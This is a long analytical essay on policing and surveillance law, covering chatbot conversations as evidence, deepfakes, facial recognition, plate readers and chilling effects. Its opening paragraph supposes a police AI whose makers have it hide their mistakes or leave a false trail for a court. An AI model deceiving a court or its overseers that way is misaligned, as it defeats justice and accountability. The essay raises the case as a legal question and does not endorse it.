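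In the second scenario, a computer makes a disastrous mistake and holds the only information that could explain it. Sampson suggests that police AI may need "candour by design", but its makers may prefer a system that hides their mistakes or leaves a false trail. He asks who would be lying, since a robot cannot commit perjury. English law has a fairly good answer, because anyone who programs a system to mislead a court could be guilty of perverting the course of justice, although proving it would be much harder.

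The third scenario is the confession to "AI-Jesus". In 2024 a chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put a screen in its confessional, where a computer-generated Jesus answered visitors' questions. The organisers said it was not a real confession and advised people not to give personal details. Sampson imagines a penitent crime boss confessing everything to it. He thinks only a contract would protect the conversation, and that courts would give the police access to it if the crime were serious enough. In *Remember Privacy?*, he claims more broadly that the state has so far always been able to get data it needed, even when someone held it in confidence.

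That claim is too sweeping for English law. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 gives special protection to certain confidential records, including those about a person's health and "spiritual counselling or assistance". The police generally cannot obtain them with an ordinary search warrant. No court seems to have decided whether this protection covers a conversation with a chatbot, and a church that told visitors not to confide in its machine would have trouble arguing that it does. Sampson's argument is stronger for terrorism, his main example, because terrorism law allows a judge to order access to such records.

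He ends the column by suggesting that the police could use an AI assistant to caution suspects correctly in any language and keep a record of the caution. This would help the people the right to silence is meant to protect, provided somebody checked the translations.

### The Boston College tapes

Sampson uses the case of the Boston College tapes to show that confidentiality will not stop the police. He analysed the case in a 2016 article, reprinted in his doctoral thesis, *Digital accountability for LEAs* (2020). In 2001 the American college began recording interviews with former paramilitaries about the conflict in Northern Ireland. Researchers promised the interviewees that nobody would release their recordings while they were alive. According to Social Science Space's *Informant Confidentiality in the Corporate University* (2012), the college later said it had authorised the researchers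 to promise confidentiality only as far as American law allowed.

The police in Northern Ireland wanted the tapes for their investigation into the death of Jean McConville, whom the Provisional IRA had abducted in 1972. At Britain's request, an American official issued subpoenas to the college in May and August 2011 under a treaty on legal assistance. The college handed over its interviews with Brendan Hughes, a former IRA commander who had died, but tried to protect interviewees who were still alive. A judge read the material in private and ordered the college to produce it.

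Two of the researchers also went to court, and lost because the treaty gave private individuals no right to obstruct a request. The appeals court added that American law does not recognise a broken promise of confidentiality as an injury in itself. In 2015 Winston Rea, a former loyalist leader, tried to stop the police from collecting his interviews. He relied on his right to private life, but judges in Northern Ireland held that any interference was lawful and necessary to prevent crime.

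Sampson concludes that an agreement between two private parties cannot keep evidence of a serious crime from investigators. He recommends that researchers warn interviewees much as police caution suspects. The argument applies at least as strongly to chatbots, whose users are seldom even promised confidentiality, and a similar on-screen warning would be easy to add.

But the courts gave the police less than his account suggests. In 2013 the American appeals court cut the number of interviews the college had to surrender from 85 to 11, because the rest were not relevant enough. Social Science Space's *Gerry Adams and Research Anonymity* (2014) reports that the police arrested Gerry Adams, then leader of Sinn Féin, over McConville's death in 2014, but released him without charge after four days. Prosecutors did bring a case against Ivor Bell, a former republican who they said was one of the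 anonymous interviewees. In 2019 the judge refused to let the jury hear the tapes, which he considered unreliable, partly because the false promise of confidentiality had left the speaker free to exaggerate or lie. The jury found that Bell had not committed the acts alleged.

In a 2016 article, Sampson predicted that anyone trying to exclude the tapes would face "substantial hurdles", and in a 2024 column he still treated the case as proof that the police win in the end. The case shows that the police can usually obtain a confidential record, but a court may still refuse to accept it as evidence. This matters for chatbots because people tell them jokes, fantasies and plots for novels as well as the truth.

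In an interview published by WSKG (2014), the law professor Noah Feldman discussed his suggestion that an oral history archive might deserve a legal privilege more than a reporter does. People who expect their words to stay secret for decades have less reason to abuse that secrecy than a White House source who wants to damage a rival next week.

### Chatbot conversations in court

The leading American ruling on chatbots concerns Bradley Heppner, a businessman whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was under investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out how he might defend himself. When federal agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home under a warrant and seized devices and papers, including about 31 documents recording these conversations. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged, which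 would have prevented prosecutors from reading them.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim in what he believed was the first American ruling on the question. Privilege between lawyer and client covers confidential communications between them for the purpose of legal advice, and he found at least two of these elements missing:

- Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff relied on a 2025 ruling, made in copyright litigation against OpenAI, that a legal discussion between two people who aren't lawyers is not privileged.
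- The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected what users typed, used it for training and might disclose it to others, including government authorities.
- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which says it cannot give any. Rakoff thought this a closer question, since Heppner said he had always meant to discuss the results with his lawyers.

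Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. If he had typed his lawyers' advice into Claude, he had also given up the privilege in that advice. A separate rule protects "work product", the material that lawyers prepare for a case, but it did not cover the documents because Heppner had acted without instructions from his lawyers. Rakoff wrote that if they had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

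The second reason is the least convincing. Email providers may also disclose messages to the authorities, yet people do not lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. Rakoff supported this reason with a January 2026 ruling in the OpenAI litigation, which held that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclose to a chatbot and that the company keeps. That ruling is weak support for reading one named man's preparations for his trial, because the dispute was about giving news publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

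The ruling is also narrower than some headlines implied. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), a commentary from an American law firm, says it would be an overstatement to claim that using AI automatically waives privilege. The agents had a warrant, so Rakoff did not hold that the police may read chatbot conversations without one. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which a court protected material a litigant had prepared with AI. The rules for civil cases expressly cover documents that the parties prepare themselves, so a person suing an employer may have more protection than a criminal defendant.

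An English court might also treat a defendant like Heppner more favourably. Litigation privilege in England can cover confidential communications with someone other than a lawyer if they were made mainly to prepare for a case. The defendant would still have to show that the conversation was confidential, which might depend on the chatbot's settings and terms.

Defence lawyers may also want these records. So (2026) reports in *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* that a British trial stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents. English lawyers are not allowed to rehearse a witness's evidence. If a chatbot has done so, the defence has a good reason to ask for the conversation, much as Sampson's first scenario suggests.

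### Ferguson's proposals for limiting access

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, also starts from the fact that the police can usually get what they ask for. He wants to change this, whereas Sampson mostly advises people to expect it. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology*, introduces Ferguson's book *Your Data Will Be Used Against You*, which came out in March 2026.

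In the book extract *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination*, Ferguson (2026) describes a student couple who travel to another American state for an abortion that is illegal in their own. An online search, the car's navigation system, their phones and number-plate readers along the road all record the trip. Investigators can get some of this data without a warrant, and the rest with only a judge's signature. Ferguson compares warrants to keys to personal data rather than barriers against the police. He considers them a weak safeguard because the standard of proof is low, the police control what the judge sees, and some of the magistrates who sign them are not lawyers.

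He argues that courts should interpret the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, to suit digital records, and that federal, state and local legislators should fill the gaps in the law. He also wants communities to have a say in which tools their police use, and companies to leave users in control of their data so that they can delete it. Finally, he thinks nobody should sell or use a new technology unless it passes what he calls the tyrant test, meaning that people would be safe even if an abusive government controlled it.

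The proposal about user control is the best answer to Sampson's claim that the state can always obtain data, because a company cannot hand over data it does not have. For years, American police had asked Google for lists of every device near a crime scene. Google showed how to prevent this when it began moving users' location histories from its servers to their phones. The protection would be weaker in Britain, where the police could seize a suspect's phone and demand the password, but they would need to have a suspect first and could no longer search everyone's records to find one.

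Ferguson's slogan "everything is evidence" also applies to records that can clear people, so deleting them can hurt the innocent. A suspect who had deleted a location history, for example, could not use it as an alibi. Users should probably be able to keep their own copies, so that an innocent person can choose to produce them. That would not have helped Liam Allan, though, because the messages he needed were on someone else's phone.

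In a mostly admiring review in Issues in Science and Technology, J. B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen objects that Ferguson's safeguards depend on judges, who have often disagreed about privacy and may not understand the technology. He also wishes the book told readers how to reduce the data they create. Another difficulty is that almost any phone would fail the tyrant test if people applied it strictly.

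### Deepfakes and the false alibi

The discussion so far has assumed that the records are genuine. In *Policing deepfakes*, a November 2025 column, Sampson asks readers to imagine being jurors in a murder trial. Pictures from several phones show the defendant at a birthday party around the time of the killing. Other guests, social media posts, a fuel receipt, petrol station footage and a police number-plate reader all support the alibi. All of this evidence is false. The defendant has faked the images, and an accomplice has driven a similar car with copied plates past the plate reader.

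This is a clever example because the false record came from a number-plate reader that was working properly, not from a deepfake. The device recorded a misleading event, which made the invented pictures more believable. Sampson says that the prosecution must leave no reasonable doubt, whereas someone offering an alibi need only show that it is likely to be true. English law is even more favourable to the defendant, who does not have to prove an alibi, and the jury must acquit if it might be true.

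The defendant in this example would still have to fake much more than a picture. English law requires the defence to give details of an alibi and its witnesses before the trial, so the police would have time to check phone records, question the guests and look for people who were really at the party. Several accomplices would also have to tell the same story under cross-examination.

Sampson writes in *Remember Privacy?* that deepfakes are "probably already" appearing in court. He gives no example, but in September 2025 a California judge threw out a civil case after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness.

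The opposite danger is that guilty people will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Lee (2026) reports in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the council, in its guidance to judges, calls this the "liar's dividend", because the claim becomes easier to make as more people learn about deepfakes. The council advises judges to look at the rest of the evidence, rather than accept such a claim merely because the technology exists or reject it out of hand.

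*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Iowa Supreme Court took much the same approach in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. The police never found the device that recorded it, and the defendant argued that AI could have made the video. But the woman recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and he produced no evidence that anyone had altered this video. The court upheld his conviction. Its approach works well when a witness knows what the picture should show, but it would help less with a stranger's doorbell footage, which the police increasingly ask the public to send them.

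### Fraudsters and hacked fridges

Sampson's essay on identity fraud explains why people believe a fake. It grew from *Ducking ID fraud*, a column in which he attacks the saying that if something looks, walks and quacks like a duck, it is probably a duck. Fraudsters present a problem, create urgency and offer a solution, and rely on victims trusting appearances. He mentions employees who sent millions after a video meeting with a fake finance director. This seems to be the fraud against the engineering firm Arup, which lost about $25 million in Hong Kong in 2024.

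Sampson recommends an old detectives' rule: assume nothing, believe no one and challenge everything. He admits that it caused serious problems when detectives applied it to victims reporting crimes, and a court that treated every recording as suspect would do similar harm. But jurors can also rely too much on the duck test, accepting a recording as real because it looks or sounds real. A cloned voice that could persuade a parent to send money could also persuade a jury that the parent's child had made a threat.

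*Chinese spycams back under the tree?*, Sampson's essay on hacked fridges, raises the possibility that someone could interfere with the device itself. His concern is disruption and fear. A hostile state that turned off thousands of routers or turned up the heating would show people that it could reach into their homes. He does not discuss planting false evidence, but his warning that anyone else can adjust whatever an owner can adjust remotely applies to that as well. An intruder who can unlock a smart door may also leave a record suggesting that the owner unlocked it.

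Something like this has happened with computers. Indian police accused the activist Rona Wilson of terrorism offences partly because of letters on his laptop. In 2021 an American forensics company, working for his defence, reported that a hacker had controlled the laptop for almost two years and planted the letters. Forged letters are less likely to be planted on a household device such as a fridge, but these devices often have poor security and few owners would notice if someone hacked them.

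### What English courts require

English criminal courts have no special test for deepfakes. Under case law from the 1970s, the party offering a recording must produce enough evidence of its origin and later handling that a jury could accept it as genuine, and the jury then decides. The party can use a copy if the court approves of how it is authenticated. Judges can exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair, but they cannot exclude relevant defence evidence on that ground, so the false alibi Sampson describes might well reach the jury.

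To show that a file has not changed, investigators usually calculate its hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file. Altering a single pixel produces a different string, so matching hashes are very good evidence that nobody has changed the file since the police first copied it, but not that it was genuine before then. Investigators cannot yet trust deepfake detection software to establish whether it was. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that the government accepts there is no failsafe way to tell whether AI made something.

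The law makes computer records easier to rely on. Until the end of the 1990s, anyone relying on one had to show that the computer had been working properly. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed that rule in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Courts then went back to presuming that computers work, and they applied that presumption in the Post Office cases.

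In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing this presumption. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the ministry wants rules that also suit AI, but software produces evidence in huge numbers of routine cases, such as driving offences, as well as in complex frauds. The technology news site DIGIT reports that any reform might treat text messages and social media posts differently from computer-generated evidence. The ministry does not seem to have published a response by early December 2026.

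CILEX, a professional body for lawyers, expects in its response *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025) that if the presumption went, courts would soon settle on standard proof of a system's integrity, and the burden would then shrink. Academics go further in the *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, calling both the old rule and the present one outdated because many AI systems produce probabilities rather than records. For example, facial recognition software that searches police custody photographs can return the wrong person while working exactly as its makers intended, so asking whether the computer was working properly tells a jury very little. The jury needs to know how often the software is wrong at the setting the police used.

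Changing the presumption alone would not have saved the Post Office's victims. According to DIGIT, the government says that those convictions resulted from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose the problems with Horizon, and that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. This is a reason for reform to also require anyone who relies on a system to disclose its error records and test results.

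## Tracking everyone, and the case for a ban

Phones, cars and cameras produce records of nearly everyone, not just the few people whose records matter in a trial. Sampson uses the word omniveillance for the state's ability to watch everyone all the time, though much of what he describes depends on cameras that companies and private individuals own. In *Remember Privacy?* he credits the word to an American lawyer, probably Josh Blackman, who used it in an article about Google Street View in the late 2000s. Blackman was worried about a company that photographed every street.

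Omniveillance is an ability, so it can exist without anybody using it. If a police force keeps a year of recordings, an officer can trace where someone went last March even though nobody was watching at the time.

### Recognising people by any sign of life

Zoemetrics, in Sampson's sense, could use a voice, a walk or a pulse, whereas facial recognition needs a face. His example in the April 2026 column *Ghost Murmur whispers the arrival of zoemetrics* is a secret tool that American forces reportedly used to find an airman who had come down in the mountains of Iran. He writes that people give off signals all the time, many of them unique to the person. In another column he mentions a prediction, in a British police report on emerging technology, that officers will confirm people's identity by their brainwaves.

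Nobody has published how Ghost Murmur works, but an older American device gives some idea of what is possible. Jetson, a prototype commissioned by the Pentagon, points an infrared laser at a person's clothes and measures the tiny vibrations from their heartbeat. Software then compares the pattern with stored ones. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that Jetson worked from 200 metres and identified people correctly more than 95 per cent of the time in good conditions. However, the person had to keep still for about 30 seconds.

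Finding the airman was probably much easier than recognising someone in a crowd. On an empty mountainside, rescuers only need to know that somebody is alive and where they are. A railway station contains thousands of heartbeats, and a system that was wrong about one person in twenty would be useless for picking out a suspect. So the rescue is evidence that remote detection is improving, but not that the police will soon identify everyone by their pulse. British data protection law defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification, so a sensor that detected a racing heart without identifying the person might escape the strictest rules.

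### Why Sampson expects a health emergency to come first

Sampson thinks a health emergency is more likely than crime to lead a government to watch everyone, and points out that "pandemic" comes from the Greek for "all people". In *Pandemic surveillance*, a December 2025 column, he calls it "a practical certainty" that AI will monitor the next pandemic, because governments will need to watch the whole population and will be able to.

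Sampson recalls that during Covid the police used drones and number plate readers to enforce limits on movement, and that some officers fined people too readily. Next time, he expects the public to volunteer data from doorbells, dashcams and the apps parents use to track their children. He then asks whether climate change, which also threatens everyone, would justify equally intrusive surveillance of traffic. It's a good question, because the size of a threat isn't enough to make surveillance proportionate. The surveillance must also reduce the threat, and there must be no less intrusive method that works as well.

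Covid supports his prediction only in part. Russia and China used facial recognition widely for pandemic purposes, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2024), an article in a data privacy journal. The British government first tested a contact-tracing app that sent information to a central database, but in June 2020 it dropped that app for one that kept contact records on people's phones. It closed the second app in 2023, a year after most emergency restrictions had ended. A government with both the need and the means to watch everyone can therefore still choose a system that does not let it do so.

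Singapore's experience is closer to Sampson's fears. Ministers promised to use data from the country's app only to trace infections, but in January 2021 they admitted that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law that limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. *Surveillance and the ‘new normal’ of COVID-19* describes a wider pattern in which new forms of surveillance persisted as the emergency subsided. Sampson asks whom people will trust to ensure that pandemic surveillance ends, but does not answer the question.

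### Convenience and emergency calls

People may also accept surveillance because it saves them time. The essay on convenience developed from *Convenience or security*, a September 2024 column about a survey of American air travellers. In the survey, 78 per cent supported biometric checks at airport security. A reported 90 per cent favoured the checks for their speed and 66 per cent for making airports safer, while only 4 per cent were concerned about privacy.

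Sampson again notes that police work seldom rests on consent. He asks whether the state may infer from passengers' acceptance of face scans that people would accept the same checks at a concert or a street party. He also mentions a cynical argument, that the state creates the queue and then offers an intrusive way to shorten it, but leaves it to others. That argument deserves more attention, because a passenger who accepts a face scan to avoid an hour's wait has not shown that they would accept one if there were no queue.

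The column behind the essay on emergencies, *Emerging technology and emergency surveillance or vice versa?*, is about people who stream video to the police during an emergency call, as the New South Wales scheme allows. The operator might ask the caller to zoom in on somebody, and at some point the caller stops being a witness and becomes part of the police operation. British rules on covert surveillance allow for an immediate response to events, but Sampson warns that stricter ones may apply if the caller is secretly filming a home. He cares less about where the line between witness and police operation falls than about whether police policies address it at all.

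### A hundred million number plates a day

According to one of the essays, automatic number plate recognition has more hits per second than Instagram. This policing tool photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and checks them against lists.

As commissioner, Sampson wrote in a *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* that the cameras covered about 15,400 traffic lanes and regularly recorded 75 to 80 million reads a day. His predecessor had called the resulting database the largest non-military one in the United Kingdom. By July 2025, in *Is this the world’s most vulnerable national ID system?*, Sampson put the daily total close to 100 million. That averages more than two reads a day for each of Britain's 41.2 million registered vehicles. The police can keep the reads for a year. Sampson has told ministers that the system's lack of its own regulatory framework is a significant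 risk.

He mostly criticises the system, however, for being too easy to fool. Drivers can buy plates that cameras can't read, or copy someone else's and leave the real owner to deal with the fines. The police accept a misread rate of 5 per cent, which means about 200,000 mistakes an hour at current volumes. Sampson wants researchers to develop an identifier that cameras can read at a distance but that is hard for criminals to copy.

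Such an identifier would help the drivers who now receive other people's penalties, but it would also close the main gaps in the plate-reader system, which is probably the nearest thing Britain has to omniveillance. Sampson is right that plate readers attract surprisingly little debate compared with facial recognition. But he discusses them mainly as a system to protect, and gives less thought to what a government could do with a year's records of everyone's journeys.

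In *License-Plate Scanning by Helicopter*, an early Schneier on Security post about the British system, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted privacy violations "that we can't even conceive of". John Catt, the peace campaigner whose police records the European Court later considered, experienced such a violation in 2005. The police had put a marker against his vehicle after seeing it near protests. When a camera in London recognised the plate, officers stopped him and his daughter under anti-terrorism powers.

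### Going missing and secret filming

In his column on the right to go missing, Sampson describes a woman who disappeared in 1972, aged 16, and was missing for 52 years. Early in 2025 West Midlands Police posted her photograph on social media, and within hours responses from the public led them to her, alive and well. He also mentions an Italian mafia boss who had been on the run for 20 years when detectives spotted him on Google Street View.

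Adults are generally free to leave without telling anyone. But the police can't know at first whether a missing person left freely, and Sampson observes that silence now looks suspicious, so trying to disappear becomes a reason to search. The danger is greatest for people who must not be found, including protected witnesses, undercover officers and those who have escaped an abusive partner. Changing their names protects them much less when cameras can recognise their faces.

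Sampson concludes that it is probably too late to go missing, but he conflates finding someone with revealing where they are. British police who trace a missing adult will normally tell the family only that the person is safe, unless the person agrees to more. That rule protects most of what a runaway wants, however good the cameras become, but it does not protect against an abuser who has his own search software.

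Sampson's essay "What can we see in the Molka Mirror" is also about private surveillance. *Molka* began as Korean slang for prank videos in the 1990s, according to *Still Being Watched*, an article in the Seoul student magazine The SNU Quill. It now refers to tiny cameras, disguised as screws or smoke detectors, that secretly film people in toilets and changing rooms. Recorded cases rose from 1,354 in 2011 to 5,363 in 2017, and more than 95 per cent of suspects were men, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Only about 5 per cent of those convicted went to prison.

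Sampson does not discuss this essay in his post about the book, but its theme is probably close to his remark in the Ghost Murmur column that "what the state has today, we'll be shopping for tomorrow". Rules for the police do not apply to a man who hides a camera in a screw, and the defence against him may itself be more surveillance. In 2025 a palace in Seoul fitted its toilets with thermal sensors to detect hidden cameras and monitors to detect anyone filming over a partition.

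The final essay, "Welcome to Shrinkworld", returns to the state and ends with the question of how far the police may shrink everyone's world to catch a suspect. The answer depends on the tool. A search of one station's cameras for a gunman lasts an hour and affects the people there, whereas the number plate system records every driver all year in case one of them becomes a suspect. If the police keep nothing about the people they were not looking for, those people's worlds shrink very little, and only during the search. But someone can later search any records the police do keep, for a reason that nobody gave at the time.

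### Facial recognition for immigration enforcement

The British government is already planning a new purpose for live facial recognition. In November 2026 the Guardian and Liberty's journalists reported that the Home Office planned to use it in a large expansion of immigration enforcement. *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026) reports that the cameras would look for people who have overstayed a visa, are due for removal, or are trying to return after removal. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the department was considering using the cameras at transport hubs and public events.

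The plans come with written safeguards. A policy of 8 October, which covers administrative as well as criminal enforcement, requires officials to give a specific justification and restrict the watchlist, and bars them from acting on an automated alert alone (The Dispute Index, *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*, 2026). The rules also include accuracy thresholds (McConvey, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, 2026).

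These rules are sensible but do not address the main objection. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch argues that looking for people suspected of an administrative breach is different in kind from looking for criminals. The Home Office could reply that the police already use live cameras to find people who missed a court date. That reply shows how the use of these cameras expands. The public first hears about murderers and rapists, but the same cameras can find other groups, and each new group seems only slightly less serious than the last.

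Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warns that a watchlist drawn from immigration databases could lead officers to stop people who are in the country lawfully. Narita points to past mistakes in eVisas, the digital records that people use to prove their immigration status, which draw on the same databases. Better software would not prevent such stops, because it would correctly recognise someone whose record is wrong.

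A longer list also produces more false alerts. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a list of 10,000 people gave about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at the default setting. A list of 100,000 overstayers would raise the rate to about one in 600, or 100 false alerts a day at a station with 60,000 passengers.

The Home Office has tried the system at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Ireland, where it led to three arrests in nine days. Harkness reports that by 5 November the government had removed the relevant documents from its website, leaving links to the trial data and operating procedures. Under English law, people should be able to find the rules that govern this kind of intrusion. The documents disappeared a day after ministers promised new laws and a watchdog for the police's use of it, though there may be an innocent explanation.

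### The American dispute over Flock

Flock Safety sells license plate readers to American police forces and lets them search one another's data. Laperruque (2026) reports in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* that dozens of cities have cancelled their contracts and that Congress is considering cutting funding for plate readers. Much of the anger at Flock followed a Washington Post investigation that found dozens of officers had used the network to stalk partners and other people they knew.

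Flock's defenders call it a vital tool against crime. Laperruque replies that crime has fallen since the pandemic in places with and without the cameras. The same problem affects the Metropolitan Police's figures for Croydon. In August 2026 Flock announced reforms, including a standard one-week limit on keeping data, whereas British police can keep theirs for a year. Critics say Flock's policy has exceptions and still relies on forces to police themselves.

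A shorter limit also does little about new uses of the cameras. Flock's FreeForm tool lets officers search its footage by description, and they regularly use it to look for people as well as cars. Some have searched for vehicles with Trump flags or bumper stickers. The federal border agency has gone further with plate readers, using AI to label driving patterns "suspicious" and flag cars for officers to stop. Taking a back road at an odd hour could be enough to get a car flagged. Criticism comes from the right as well as the left. Matthew Cavedon and Bondank (2026) at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that a company that promised to read number plates has built something that can track dissenters.

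### The argument for not building it

Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argued in The Guardian in July 2026 that societies should refuse such systems. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, the version on Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, they ask readers to imagine speed cameras that enforce every rule. The system would detect someone dropping litter or crossing the road in the wrong place, identify them, report them to the authorities and fine them on the spot.

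They are most concerned about chilling effects, in which people who feel watched censor themselves and avoid things they are entitled to do. Penney identifies four causes:

- surveillance itself;
- personalisation, when a warning or penalty is aimed at a particular person;
- uncertainty about what the watchers know or forbid;
- the authority of whoever is watching.

The four effects add up, and AI can combine them because it does the analysis that once required people. East Germany needed huge numbers of informers to learn what its citizens were saying, whereas a modern state could have software read their messages.

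The most original part of the essay is about social progress. Schneier and Penney note that society treated same-sex relationships and cannabis first as immoral and illegal, then as moral but illegal, and finally as both moral and legal. They argue that opinion could change only because some people broke the law and others saw that no harm followed. If enforcement had been perfect, few people would have dared to break it. Schneier and Penney go further here than most replies to the nothing-to-hide slogan, because they defend some conduct that was illegal. They overstate their case when they say progress would become "impossible", since people also change laws by arguing and voting, but those methods are slower when the people with most to say are afraid to be seen.

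Their reasoning also applies when the technology makes no mistakes. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), the journalist James Ball notes that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed that it works badly. He imagines an American government that infiltrates protesters' group chats with AI personas and loads the protesters' faces into a recognition system before the march begins. Ball says all the technology for this exists and only policy and budgets now stand in the way. Better software reduces misidentification, but it makes this danger worse.

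### How strong the evidence for chilling effects is

It is hard to count things that people decided not to do. The best-known attempts compare behaviour before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Penney examined monthly visits over 32 months to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda, which are legal to read about. After the revelations, visits abruptly fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation, and the earlier upward trend reversed.

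Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker ran a similar study of Google searches, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017). They asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble, then compared how popular the terms were in 11 countries before and after June 2013. Searches for the riskier terms fell. Because the study compares risky terms with harmless ones, a general change in how people used Google can't easily explain the result. In both studies, though, other news may have affected interest in the same subjects.

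In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring them online. All the participants then saw a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made some people, chiefly those who considered such monitoring justified, less willing to voice an opinion they thought others did not share.

All this evidence concerns the internet, and a camera in the street may affect people differently. When the London Policing Ethics Panel surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners in 2019, 38 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used live facial recognition. The Home Office's later survey found smaller numbers for public areas in general. Neither survey measured what people do. Ball, who fears the technology, concedes that London filled up with cameras and "life continues largely unchanged",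 though he says this is because nobody watches most of the footage.

The best evidence about behaviour in public comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared government purchases of facial recognition with records of local unrest. People protest more in good weather, which is unrelated to what the authorities have bought. The researchers found that good weather produced less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology. This suggests that facial recognition can suppress protest where the state punishes protesters, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be in Cardiff.

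In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police appear to have identified him from pictures on social media and then used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and warned of the chilling effect on others.

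Sampson does not deny any of this. In evidence published by UK Parliament, he told a parliamentary committee that surveillance technology can have a chilling effect on people's exercise of their rights. The disagreement is over how large the effect is in a democracy, which nobody has measured. A researcher could do so fairly cheaply by comparing attendance at similar events with and without the cameras.

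### What the campaigners want

Liberty, the human rights organisation that represented Ed Bridges, called for a ban on facial recognition after he won his case in 2020. By December 2025 it was asking the government to halt its expansion until safeguards were in place, which implies that some safeguards might be good enough. Big Brother Watch has campaigned to end the use of live facial recognition by police and companies. Its call for an immediate stop was supported by 65 MPs and peers in 2023, and it has since asked the Metropolitan Police to stop at least until Parliament has legislated.

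Sampson's position is close to that of the campaigners who want a halt until Parliament acts, since he also wants a statute. But he would let the police carry on in the meantime, and the campaigners fear that the cameras will be too common to remove by the time Parliament decides.

### Replies open to Sampson

Sampson could say that a ban on one tool misses most of the problem. In an earlier column, Sampson called it irrational to demonise a single application, and a ban on police cameras would leave doorbells, smart glasses and hidden cameras untouched. This is a good argument for wider rules but a weaker one against a ban, because the police, unlike doorbell owners, can arrest people.

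The International Bar Association's *The evolution of surveillance technology* reports that he has also compared live facial recognition to "spearfishing", on the grounds that the cameras do not see people who are not on the watchlist. The comparison is partly right, because officers receive no alert about most passers-by. But the system still has to scan every face, and a government can change the watchlist without changing the cameras.

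Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, told the Home Office that bans prevent anyone from gathering the facts that good regulation needs. This argument is weakened by the police's failure to use the past decade to gather them. A temporary ban with an exception for controlled trials would produce better evidence than the present expansion.

Sampson's best reply is that a ban would also harm people, such as a groomed child whom a camera might have found. Schneier and Penney do not discuss such cases. Supporters of a complete ban would have to accept that harm. Narrow exceptions, like those in the European Union's ban, are meant to avoid it, but anyone who proposes them is again relying on safeguards.

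### Whether safeguards last

Sampson can therefore accept that the technology could watch everyone and that being watched changes how people behave. But his argument also depends on assuming that today's limits will still hold under a different government, or when the present one wants to use the cameras for something else. Supporters of a ban reject that assumption.

Some British history supports Sampson. Parliament's deadlines for deleting DNA profiles have survived several changes of prime minister and governing party, and the Covid restrictions ended. But some of the best evidence against Sampson comes from Sampson himself. As he was leaving office in 2023, he called the government's plan to abolish safeguards for biometrics and public cameras "tantamount to vandalism", according to The Record's *UK government accused of ‘vandalism’ over abolishing biometrics safeguards*. The same government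 wanted to let the police search passport photographs, which people had supplied to travel.

Police use of facial recognition can also grow without a change of government or a minister announcing a new purpose, simply because the software improves. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, police face searches of the national database rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021, then jumped to 85,000 in 2022 after a software upgrade. The recent rate of 25,000 a month would amount to about 300,000 a year.

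A ban can fail in the same way. Virginia stopped its local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022. Its police then received live alerts from a private camera network until a public outcry ended the scheme. In Britain, no Parliament can bind the next, so a later one could repeal either Sampson's safeguards or a ban.

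The case for a ban is that it would slow down a later government that wanted to expand surveillance. That government would first have to buy equipment, train officers and win a public argument, whereas with a national network already in place it could widen the watchlist in an afternoon. This advantage is shrinking, because towns are already full of networked cameras and a supplier can add recognition to many of them with software.

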